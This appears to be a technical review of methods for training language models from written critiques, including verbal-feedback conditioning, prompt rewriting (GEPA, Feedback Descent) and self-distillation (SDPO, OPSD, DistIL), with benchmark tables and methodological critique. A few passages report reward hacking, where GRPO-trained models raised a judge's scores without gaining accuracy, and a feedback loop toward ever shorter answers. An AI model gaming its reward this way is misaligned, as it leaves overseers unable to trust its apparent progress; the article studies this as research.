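In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the written critique itself as an instruction. After a judge comments on an answer, they place the comment before the task and train the model to produce that answer. The model learns which kinds of answer go with which kinds of comment. After training, the user puts praise such as "Accurate and clear; concise and coherent reasoning; correct conclusion" before a new task, and the model writes an answer to match.

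If training works perfectly, the probability of answer $y$ to task $x$ after comment $c$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $p(c \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the judge would make this comment about this answer. Suppose the original model answers correctly 20% of the time, and the judge writes "correct and clear" about 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Among all answers, 18% are correct and get this comment, and 4% are wrong and get it. A model asked for an answer that is "correct and clear" should then be right in 18 of 22 cases, or 82%.

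Bad answers are useful in this scheme because they teach the model what criticism refers to. On MATH500, the trained model got 68.5% right when the researchers asked for an answer worthy of praise, but 17.1% when they put remarks such as "Incoherent and incomplete" before the task.

In a second stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts that place praise before the task. The judge comments on each answer, and the model trains on the answer paired with that comment. If an answer meant to earn praise is wrong, it becomes an example of an answer that earns criticism.

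Qwen2.5-7B's average on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and to 38.7% after the second. GRPO reached 38.4% using numerical scores from the same judge, GPT-5-nano. Training on comments therefore worked about as well as training on scores, even though comments contain much more information. The judge's scores for GRPO's answers climbed higher during training without any gain in accuracy. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO was partly training the model to produce answers the judge scored highly, whether or not they were correct.

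The method still works with rough comments. In a scaled-down version of the experiment, comments in the style of a professional reviewer led to scores of 35.3%, and vaguer ones in the style of an ordinary user led to 32.8%. Praise for brevity caused more trouble because it led the model to write shorter answers, which were praised in turn, and training on those answers made later ones shorter still. The researchers had to remove comments about length to stop this.

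They also relied on scores more than the title suggests. For the first stage, they used correctness to pick one right and one wrong answer to each problem. They then used the judge's numerical scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

They also trained a model only to predict the judge's critiques, and its score on the mathematics tests fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. RLTF used more detailed critiques and continued reinforcement learning alongside the prediction, so predicting critiques may be useful only as an addition to training on the task.

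### Leaving the weights alone

A language model can use a critique without training, just by reading it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes methods by how long the effect lasts. A critique that changes the model's weights affects everything the model does afterwards. One that the model reads while working improves only the current piece of work, unless someone stores the lesson, for example in the prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task.

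*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) presents a method for improving prompts in this way. The system tries a prompt on a few tasks and records the model's reasoning, its scores and any text the checker produced, such as error messages or a list of failed criteria. A language model reads these records, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same few tasks, the system tests it on a larger set and keeps it for further revision.

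One prompt began as a single line asking the model to write a search query, given a question and a summary of the first search's results. The final version is about a page long. It tells the model not to rephrase the original question and to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

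GEPA keeps every prompt that does best on at least one task and picks among them at random for the next revision. This resembles the "set of policies" rule for vector rewards, with a separate score for each task. GEPA raised its average score on four tests by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when it always revised the prompt with the best overall score.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on the model Qwen3-8B, allowing GRPO 24,000 attempts per test.

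| Test | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several sources) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
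| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher on five of the six tests with a fraction of the attempts. It used most of those attempts to choose between prompts, and needed only 79 to 737 training attempts to find its best ones. The count of attempts excludes calls to the model that rewrites the prompts.

GRPO was a weak baseline here. It raised the score by one point on HotpotQA and lowered it by one on IFBench. Most of its runs trained only a small set of added weights, though Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result when they trained all of the model's weights. They also note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of attempts. The comparison shows that rewriting a prompt can be much more efficient when attempts are limited, but not how the methods would compare if GRPO ran until it stopped improving.

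*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) applies the same idea to anything that can be written as text, including prompts, drawings written as code, and molecules. A language model reads all the earlier feedback and proposes a new version of the best design so far. An evaluator picks the better of the two and explains the choice. The explanation is added to the feedback even if the new version loses. In tests of prompts for Qwen3-8B, Feedback Descent scored about as well as GEPA on three of four tasks and 7.7 points higher on HoVer. The paper takes its GRPO figures from the GEPA paper, so they aren't a second, independent comparison with reinforcement learning.

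In a different comparison, the molecule experiment tested the method over 1,000 steps against REINVENT, which trains a molecule generator by reinforcement learning, and against versions of the method that received less feedback. The goal was to design drug-like molecules that a simulation predicts will bind to a given protein. After each proposal, the feedback described the molecule's chemical properties, its simulated fit with the protein and similar known compounds. The scores are averages over six proteins.

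| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| REINVENT | 8.90 |
| Feedback Descent | 9.91 |
| Only told whether each molecule beat the last | 8.17 |
| Explanations shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |
| No feedback, independent tries | 8.13 |
| Best molecule for each protein in a database of 260,155 | 9.89 |

Besides written feedback, Feedback Descent drew on a general language model, a description of the protein and databases of known compounds, so the comparison with REINVENT doesn't isolate the effect of using words instead of numbers. The reduced versions of Feedback Descent give a fairer test. Knowing only which molecule was better barely improved on independent tries, and explanations of the wrong molecules were worse than no explanations, so the gain came from accurate information about the particular molecule.

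Methods like these work on models whose weights are not available, and what they learn can transfer between models. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points. But the model's weights don't change, so it has to read the long prompt again every time, and a search for a molecule that binds to another protein starts with the same model as before. Tayal and colleagues add that stored lessons can go out of date and that mistaken ones spread errors to later tasks.

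Some skills also seem hard to put into a prompt. In the RLTF paper's tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Feedback Descent raised the LitBench story score from 4.20 to 8.25, well above GRPO's 6.83. On Knights and Knaves it left accuracy at 5.5%, while training on the critiques had raised it to at least 80%. A small model can probably follow advice on making a story more vivid. Advice to test each islander's statement for contradictions is just as easy to write, but following it requires a long chain of logic without error, and that seems to require training that changes the weights.

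## Self-distillation: the model rescores its own attempt after reading the feedback

Self-distillation is meant to make the benefit of reading feedback permanent. The software shows the model feedback on its attempt, finds where the model would now write something different, and trains it to write that without the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues introduced one version, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in January 2026. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) counts more than two hundred works in this line of research by August of that year.

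### From a comment to token advantages

In one example from Hübotter and colleagues, Qwen3-8B has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, which includes n because a Python range stops just before its second number. The feedback is "Don't include n", so the range should now be `range(1, n)`.

SDPO turns such a comment into an update in four steps:

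1. The policy writes an attempt from the task alone.
2. The environment, such as a program that runs the code, returns text about the attempt.
3. The software adds this text to the model's input and runs the model over the same attempt again. The model writes nothing new, but at each position it gives every possible next token a new probability.
4. The software moves the policy's original probabilities towards the new ones.

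The model with the feedback in its input is the self-teacher. The advantage of token $v$ at position $t$ is

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the task, $f$ the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the part of the attempt before that position.

Suppose that after `range(1, n` the policy gives the plus sign a probability of 0.60 and the closing bracket 0.30 without the feedback, and 0.05 and 0.90 with the feedback in its input. The plus sign's advantage is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5, so training makes it less likely. The bracket's is log(0.90/0.30), or about +1.1, so training makes it more likely. The feedback doesn't concern tokens such as `def`, so their probabilities hardly change and their advantages stay near zero. These probabilities are invented. When Hübotter and colleagues measured real ones, only a few tokens changed much. The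 changes showed how to correct the range, although the feedback contained no corrected code.

GRPO would give all these tokens the same advantage, whether or not they were part of the mistake.

SDPO also gives advantages to tokens that the policy could have written but didn't. This directly raises the probability of a replacement, whereas under Text2Grad the policy has to find one by sampling. It may also help with omissions. In the earlier program that crashed on an empty class, the self-teacher could give "if" a higher probability at the point where the policy started the division.

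To save memory, the software calculates separate advantages only for the 100 most likely tokens at each position and treats the rest as one group. An attempt of 500 tokens still gets about 50,000 advantages. Rescoring adds little computing time because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once but has to write new ones one at a time.

SDPO's advantages measure how the feedback changes the model's probabilities, and following those changes may not raise the reward. For example, SDPO can penalise good tokens if the model misreads an error message. Its advantages can be wrong in the same direction every time, whereas GRPO's are noisy but point towards a higher reward on average.

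Errors can also build up because the policy and the self-teacher share their weights. Hübotter and colleagues therefore keep the self-teacher close to the original model. On programming problems, the best accuracy during training was 36.1% when the self-teacher always used the policy's latest weights. It was 48.8% when the self-teacher kept the original weights, and 49.3% to 50.6% when its weights changed slowly.

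### What SDPO gains on programs

The main test used 131 competition problems from LiveCodeBench v6. Feedback during training came from a random half of each problem's tests, and the final score used the full set. Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% accuracy. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts.

Training and scoring appear to use the same problems, so these figures measure how well each method learns from practice on a problem, not how well the model handles new ones. Comparing SDPO with GRPO is still fair because both had the same practice, but the paper's comparison of SDPO with Claude Sonnet 4's leaderboard score of 40.5% is less fair.

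SDPO differs from GRPO both in what the feedback contains and in how precisely it assigns credit. SDPO still beat GRPO when its advantages were averaged over each attempt, so that every token got the same value. Some of the gain therefore came from the content of the feedback. Giving each written token its own advantage worked better, and also giving advantages to the alternative tokens at each position worked best.

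The self-teacher's input can include text from the environment, such as an error message or a failed test, and a successful attempt at the same problem, if the policy has produced one in the current group. The researchers varied this input and trained for 60 updates.

| What the self-teacher read | Self-teacher before training | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the environment | 32.5% | 39.9% |
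| A successful attempt | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the attempt under review | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Error messages alone helped less than a successful attempt, and most of the advantage over GRPO appeared only when the self-teacher received both. A successful attempt shows one way to solve the problem, while an error message is available even when every attempt has failed. When the self-teacher was also given the attempt under review, it was more likely to repeat that attempt. Its new answer got the same result from the environment as the old one in 30% of cases, compared with 10% when the attempt was left out.

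The method depends on the model's ability to make sense of feedback. SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO with Qwen3-0.6B, but its lead grew with larger Qwen3 models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older small model, it did worse than GRPO. Mixing the two kinds of advantage helped Qwen3-0.6B and slightly hurt Qwen3-8B. The largest model in these comparisons had 8 billion weights, so the trend may not hold for the much larger models that leading companies train.

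### When the only feedback is a score

SDPO can also work on tasks that return only pass or fail. In that case, the self-teacher reads a successful attempt from the same group, and its probabilities show where a failed attempt should have gone differently. As in GRPO, at least one attempt has to succeed, but each failure gets more detailed corrections.

Hübotter and colleagues tested this on science questions and on choosing the right call to a software tool. They gave each method five hours on the same hardware and report an average accuracy of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. Averaging the individual results gives 70.0% and 66.8% instead, and these results vary a lot by subject.

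| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from chemistry. On the other four tasks, SDPO averages 67.4% and GRPO 67.1%.

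SDPO's answers were also about a third as long. In one chemistry example, the GRPO model used 5,549 tokens, repeated the same calculation four times and chose the wrong option. The SDPO model chose the right one in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues present this as more efficient reasoning, but the shorter answer reads more like an informed guess than a calculation, because the model cites a typical range for such molecules and picks an option within it as "a reasonable estimate".

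### Practising on one hard problem

With a pass-or-fail reward, a model practising on a single problem learns nothing until it has already solved the problem, but error messages could help it before then. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B rarely solves. On the hard problems, 64 attempts include a correct program less than half the time, and on the very hard ones, less than 3% of the time. SDPO updated the model after every 16 attempts. The table shows how often each method found a solution within 2,750 attempts.

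| Method | 19 hard problems | 9 very hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tries | 72.3% | 41.5% |
| One long conversation containing the feedback | 68.4% | 35.6% |
| SDPO | 78% | 53.2% |

On the very hard problems, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as the other two methods to reach a 22% chance of success. After 321 attempts, it solved one problem that neither of them solved. The conversation method may have done badly because the software had to delete the oldest feedback to stay within the amount of text the model can read.

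At the start, the self-teacher failed every time on 78% of these problems, even with feedback on an attempt. It could still help the policy fix one mistake, which led to new attempts and new error messages. The test left out problems that no method solved, so it compares how soon the methods find solutions, not how often this kind of practice works on hard problems in general.

### Showing the self-teacher a worked solution

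*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) introduced a closely related method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), at about the same time as SDPO. Its self-teacher reads a reference solution instead of feedback on the attempt. In one example, the task is to find the derivative of $3x^2 + 2x - 5$ at $x = 2$. The self-teacher's input also contains the solution, $6x + 2 = 14$, and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The self-teacher then rescores the policy's attempt, as in SDPO.

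The solution is the same whatever the policy writes, but the update still depends on the attempt because the software compares the probabilities at each position the attempt reaches. The attempt doesn't have to be complete. Zhao and colleagues stopped it after 1,024 tokens, often long before a final answer, and found no consistent benefit from continuing to 4,096. OPSD therefore needs no checker, but it needs a solution to every training problem.

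The two methods also measure the gap between policy and self-teacher differently. If $\pi$ is the policy's distribution over the next token and $q$ the self-teacher's, the usual choices are

$$\text{reverse KL} = \sum_v \pi(v)\log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)}, \qquad \text{forward KL} = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{\pi(v)}.$$

SDPO's advantages follow from the reverse KL, but its experiments use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between the reverse and forward KL. OPSD uses the forward KL, which, as Robert and Qader explain, changes the model's raw score for each token in proportion to $q(v) - \pi(v)$. In the range example, this difference would be 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55 for the plus sign and 0.90 − 0.30 = +0.60 for the bracket.

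The choice of divergence had a large effect. On the 2025 AIME test, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 updates with the forward KL, but reached only 37.5% with the reverse KL and 36.9% with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Zhao and colleagues also had to limit how much any single token could contribute to the loss. Without a limit, connecting words that reflect a style of reasoning contributed more than mathematical terms, and accuracy eventually dropped.

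The next table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

| Model | Before training | Imitating the solutions | GRPO, best point | OPSD, after 100 updates | OPSD, best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

All the models got worse when trained to imitate the solutions directly, but improved when the solutions were used through a self-teacher. Only the smallest model clearly did better with OPSD than with GRPO. For the other two, OPSD's lead depends on picking the stopping point with the best test scores.

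SDPO showed the opposite pattern, with larger models gaining the most. It may be easier for a small model to follow a worked solution than to diagnose a fault from an error message. OPSD also generated much less text than GRPO, with one short attempt per problem instead of eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. However, Robert and Qader report that each update takes about twice as long, and they warn that self-distillation can narrow the range of solutions a model tries and teach it to rely on information it won't have later.

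### General advice for open-ended tasks

Many requests have neither a checker nor a reference solution. For these, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft proposed Experiential Learning in July 2026. A language model acting as a coach judges the policy's answer against a rubric, then turns its judgments into advice that would also apply to similar tasks.

In one example, the policy writes a chapter for a travel guide and calls Morocco an "amazing country with amazing food and amazing culture". A judge would give this a score, while the coach advises the writer to "use varied and specific descriptors rather than repeating general superlatives". A frozen copy of the original model receives this advice in its input. Training then moves the policy's token probabilities on the policy's answer toward those of the frozen copy by minimizing the reverse KL divergence.

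The advice is general because the full critique made the policy worse at following instructions. In the comparison of feedback types described earlier, the critique led to almost as high a grade as the advice. But on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, the small policy fell from 68.0% to 64.6% with the critique, while it scored 68.8% with the advice. Ye and colleagues think that a teacher with a critique in its input starts to write like a critic, and that the policy copies this. When the teacher's input also included the policy's answer, training broke down within a few updates. Hübotter and colleagues likewise got worse results when the self-teacher's input included the attempt.

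For the main experiment, Ye and colleagues trained two models on 7,500 real user requests. They compared Experiential Learning with GRPO on a score from 1 to 10, using the same rubrics and the same model as coach or judge. In the results below, the coach or judge was each policy's original version.

| Test | Qwen3-8B: before / GRPO / advice | OLMo-3-7B: before / GRPO / advice |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (new requests like those in training) | 78.1 / 79.2 / 80.0 | 75.7 / 76.0 / 77.1 |
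| AlpacaEval | 34.5 / 37.3 / 40.0 | 43.6 / 45.9 / 50.8 |
| WildBench | 17.6 / 18.4 / 21.8 | 39.0 / 42.1 / 47.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 29.1 / 30.5 / 31.0 | 21.8 / 23.3 / 26.2 |
| Creative writing | 73.8 / 74.3 / 76.0 | 78.7 / 78.8 / 78.8 |

Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as coach and judge. Across both sets of results, advice did better than GRPO in 18 of 20 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. The gains were small on requests like those in training and larger on WildBench. The researchers take this difference as a sign that scores encourage reward hacking.

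A stronger coach didn't reliably lead to higher scores. OLMo-3-7B scored 50.8 on AlpacaEval after coaching from its own original version and 48.5 after coaching from GPT-4o. This suggests that coaching helped more by directing the policy's existing abilities towards the rubric than by supplying the coach's superior knowledge. However, GPT-4o graded every test, so the results partly reflect the kinds of answers it tends to rate highly.

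### A better teacher can make the policy worse

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, June 2026) shows that self-distillation is not always safe, even when the policy moves towards a self-teacher that is better than it. The paper identifies two faults in earlier objectives and proposes a method called DistIL to repair them.

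In the paper's example of the first fault, a policy chooses between an excellent, a mediocre and a bad answer. The teacher gives both the excellent and the bad answer more often than the policy does, and the mediocre one much less often. The teacher's average reward is still higher than the policy's. The last two columns show the result of a small update towards the teacher, calculated from the paper's formulas with a step size of 0.1.

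| Answer | Reward | Policy | Teacher | After a reverse-KL step | After a cross-entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | 55.2% | 51.5% |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The reverse KL makes the policy worse because it compares the policy's and the teacher's probabilities as ratios, and weights those ratios by the policy's own probabilities. The mediocre answer is nine times as likely under the policy as under the teacher, so it loses a lot of probability. Most of that probability goes to the bad answer, because the policy produces the excellent answer too rarely for it to gain much.

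DistIL instead minimises the cross-entropy,

$$H(q, \pi) = -\sum_v q(v) \log \pi(v),$$

which moves every probability the same fraction of the way towards the teacher's. Here each one moves by a tenth of the gap, and so does the average reward, from 0.275 to 0.280.

The damage from the reverse KL would be temporary if the teacher stayed fixed and training continued until the policy matched it, since the policy would then earn 0.325 too. But the teacher often changes during training, and training usually stops earlier, so a bad direction can still matter.

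The objection applies to the reverse KL in SDPO's formula and in Experiential Learning. Agrawal and colleagues also direct it at OPSD, which they describe as using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. But OPSD's main experiments use the forward KL, which equals the cross-entropy minus a term that doesn't depend on the policy. So apart from the limit on each token's contribution, OPSD already uses the per-token update that DistIL recommends.

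### Early choices with late consequences

The other fault is that a choice that causes trouble only later can go uncorrected. A model might start a proof with an approach that looks reasonable but needs a step it can't carry out. SDPO and OPSD compare probabilities at each position separately. If the self-teacher gives the opening the same probabilities as the model did, the opening gets no correction, however badly the rest of the proof goes.

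In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, the policy and the teacher both choose each of three opening moves, a, b and c, a third of the time. Their next choices are the same after b and c but differ after a, where the policy is too limited to match the teacher. Position-by-position updates never change the opening probabilities. An update that accounts for later differences lowers the probability of a from 1/3 to 1/5 and raises b and c to 2/5 each. Only b earns a reward, so the average reward rises from 1/3 to 2/5.

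The example shows that position-by-position updates lose information, but avoiding disagreement helps only when disagreement tends to come with low reward. The teacher's own average reward is only 1/3. If a had been the rewarded move, the same update would have cut the average reward from 1/3 to 1/5.

DistIL adds this later disagreement to the update. It penalizes each token based on the average cross-entropy between the policy and the teacher at the positions after it, so choices that lead to large gaps between the two become less likely. But cross-entropy can be high even when they agree. If both give the same two words a 50% chance each, it is 0.69. The penalty can therefore discourage an opening just because many good continuations follow it.

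The evidence for this repair is mixed. On materials science questions, DistIL did better than a version without the penalty. Hübotter and colleagues had already tried including later disagreement in SDPO and found no measurable gain.

### What DistIL guarantees

Agrawal and colleagues prove that a small enough cross-entropy step of size $\eta$ changes the average reward from $J(\pi)$ to

$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \eta\,\Delta + O(\eta^2),$$

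where $\Delta$ is how much more reward the teacher earns than the policy. If the teacher is better, the policy improves. The proof assumes that the policy is flexible enough to move directly towards the teacher. It also holds fixed the partial attempts from which the model continues, so it supports the switch to cross-entropy but not the penalty for later disagreement.

The guarantee depends on the teacher being better than the policy on average, which isn't always true. On most of the hard programming problems, SDPO's self-teacher failed every time at the start, and the policy nearly always failed too. With $\Delta$ close to zero, the theorem guarantees almost nothing, but SDPO still found solutions.

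A second theorem covers a whole training run with a fixed teacher. After $n$ updates, the policy's shortfall relative to the teacher is at most proportional to $n^{-1/4}$, or $n^{-1/2}$ if the teacher nearly always makes the same choices. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many updates in the first case and 4 times as many in the second. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will outperform its teacher, although SDPO's policy did outperform its initial self-teacher.

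The experiments compare DistIL with the earlier methods on science questions, programming and mathematics. For mathematics, the researchers trained on 738 very hard problems, including some that a 4-billion-weight model had failed to solve in 512 tries, and showed the self-teacher the solutions. The science figures are averages over four subjects, and the mathematics figures over five tests.

| Test | GRPO | SDPO | OPSD | DistIL |
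|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 73.0% | not tested | 76.1% |
| Science, Olmo3-7B | 62.7% | 68.8% | not tested | 71.9% |
| LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B | 40.5% | 46.7% | not tested | 48.2% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 55.8% | 56.1% | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 66.4% | 67.3% | 67.4% | 68.0% |

GRPO did not change the mathematics scores, because it cannot learn from groups with no correct attempt. All three self-distillation methods scored at least slightly higher. DistIL beat OPSD by 1.4 points with the smaller model and 0.6 with the larger. Because OPSD also used the forward KL in this comparison, that gap roughly measures what DistIL's penalty for later disagreement adds.

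Differences of this size are hard to separate from chance. Hübotter and colleagues reported 56.8% for SDPO on biology with Qwen3-8B, while Agrawal and colleagues got 63.6% with the same method, model and time limit. The two results differ by almost 7 points, more than twice DistIL's average lead over SDPO in science. The evidence that self-distillation can learn from problems where GRPO gets no signal is much stronger than the evidence that any one way of measuring the gap between policy and teacher is better than the others.

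## Whether the explanation itself produces the gain

Models trained on written feedback often do better than models trained on scores, but this may not be because they learned why they had failed. The feedback may have contained the answer, or the training may have used more computing time. Distillation also adjusts probabilities at every position in an attempt, which might help regardless of what the feedback says.

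### Ruling out other explanations

Each rival explanation suggests an experiment that could rule it out.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| More computing time | Give both methods the same time on the same hardware |
| The feedback contained the answer | Remove the answer, or give nothing but the answer |
| Any token-level signal helps | Use empty feedback, or feedback on a different task |
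| Chance | Repeat the training and use more test problems |
| The model saw the test during pretraining | Use problems published after the model |
| A quirk of one model family | Repeat the experiment with an unrelated model |

Robert and Qader, whose August 2026 review covers self-distillation for mathematics, ask for four of these controls: empty or random feedback, equal computing time, recent tests and a second model family. They ran no experiments, but the results they collect show that gains can easily be misleading. The AIME test has only thirty questions, so one more right answer raises the score by over three points. Two runs of the same model with different random draws can differ by as much as fifteen points. Some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory. Qwen models can also improve when the training signal is random, but Llama and OLMo models don't.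 This is a serious concern here because most of the self-distillation experiments described so far used Qwen models.

Comparing methods after equal numbers of steps can also give one of them more computing time. In one test with Qwen3-8B, a step took 20.6 seconds with OPSD, which shows the self-teacher a worked solution, and 11.2 seconds with GRPO, so OPSD would get almost twice the time. Hübotter and colleagues' science experiments avoid this problem by using a fixed time limit.

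### Solutions to the wrong problem

If OPSD works by passing on the content of the solution, it should fail when the self-teacher reads a solution to a different problem. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) tested this, telling the self-teacher that the example was neither a solution nor a hint. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

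| Model | Before training | Right solution | Solution to another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9% | 40.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7% | 23.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 31.1% | 41.4% |

The wrong solution did at least as well as the right one with every model, and ten points better with the largest. Ichihara and colleagues then varied the self-teacher's input when training Qwen3-4B.

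| What the self-teacher read besides the problem | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% |
| The final answer | 15.3% |
| The right solution | 23.1% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 26.1% |
| The same algebra solution every time | 28.5% |
| That algebra solution with an error added | 29.6% |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9% |

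A single algebra solution containing a mistake was more useful than the correct solution to each problem. The policy can't have gained much from that solution's content, but the poor results for physics and for 1 + 1 show that the choice of text still matters.

In the first row, accuracy fell from 18.7% to 0.8%, which is strange. The self-teacher and the policy start as the same model, so if they also read the same input, they should agree and the policy should have almost nothing to learn. Something in this training procedure seems to damage the model, so some texts may look helpful partly because they prevent the damage. Each row also comes from a single training run.

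An unrelated solution might help by bringing out abilities the model already has. Qwen3 models can answer directly or write a long chain of reasoning first. In OPSD's usual arrangement, the policy answers directly while the self-teacher is in reasoning mode, so their probabilities differ even if the self-teacher reads nothing extra. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, which averaged 35.6% on four mathematics tests before training. With a self-teacher in reasoning mode, the model's average rose to 59.4% when the self-teacher read the right solution and 60.3% when it read none. With a self-teacher that answered directly, the average rose to 59.5% with the right solution and 67.6% with a mismatched one. Training moved the policy's predictions more towards those of the original model in reasoning mode than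 in the direction the solution pushed them.

The right solution may still add a little. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with several kinds of reference and tested it on 384 problems. The model gained 1.8 points with no reference, 1.7 with the answer to a different problem, 2.4 with the right answer and 3.1 with a polished solution. More than half of the largest gain needed no reference. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no reference could be due to chance, given how many kinds of reference the researchers compared.

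They also tested a second model family, the control that Robert and Qader recommend. After 50 updates with SmolLM3-3B, a self-teacher that read the complete reasoning gave a result 2 points better than one with no reference. After 100 updates, the model was worse than before training in both cases, though it declined less with the reasoning.

Zheng and Dou (2026), in *Shuffled OPSD*, went further and scrambled the words of the problem for both the policy and the self-teacher, while the self-teacher also read an intact solution to a different problem. Accuracy on normally worded test problems was 42.8% with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 39.3% for ordinary OPSD. With the two larger models, the advantage was just over one point. Scrambling the solution as well lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.4 points. Each result comes from one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise, but a model can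 benefit from this kind of training without reading a coherent problem and its solution.

All these experiments used reference solutions in mathematics, not comments on an attempt. Shuffled explanations hurt performance in the earlier molecule experiment, which left the model's weights unchanged, so a model can depend on accurate feedback when the task requires facts it doesn't have.

### A critique that follows the attempt

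In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared a binary reward, a reference solution and a critique of the attempt. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems that it solved less than a third of the time. To write the critique, a larger model, QwQ-32B, read both the attempt and the reference solution. It copied the correct steps, replaced the first wrong step with a correct one, and finished the solution in the style of the attempt. The self-teacher then read this text instead of the reference solution. The table shows results on 30 other problems, with 12 attempts at each.

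| Training | Average accuracy | Most common answer is right | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward (GRPO) | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Critique of the attempt | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Both the critique and the reference solution contain the answer, so a leaked answer can't easily explain the gap between them. But 5.3 points on 30 problems is fewer than two problems, and Kara and Ersoy used the test results to choose the best stopping point for each figure. All three methods generated the same amount of text per update, but that count leaves out the work of the 32-billion-weight critic.

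The token advantages suggest why the critique did better. A self-teacher given the reference solution assigned negative advantages to most tokens even in an entirely correct attempt, because the reference was worded differently and solved the problem another way. A self-teacher given the critique assigned positive advantages to the correct steps and strongly negative ones to the tokens after an error.

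This pattern depended on which steps the critic copied. If it called a step correct without repeating it, the self-teacher marked that step down. If it quoted a wrong step before explaining the error, the self-teacher marked that step up. Kara and Ersoy think this happens because language models tend to repeat text they have just read. A comment that is clear to a person can therefore train the model in the wrong direction. The same tendency may explain why Hübotter and colleagues and Ye and colleagues got worse results when the self-teacher's input included the attempt.

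The experiment is evidence that feedback works better when it follows the attempt closely, but it doesn't separate the effect of explaining the error from the effect of the corrected solution that comes with the explanation. Kara and Ersoy could have tested this by giving the self-teacher the corrected steps without the comments, or a critique of a different attempt.

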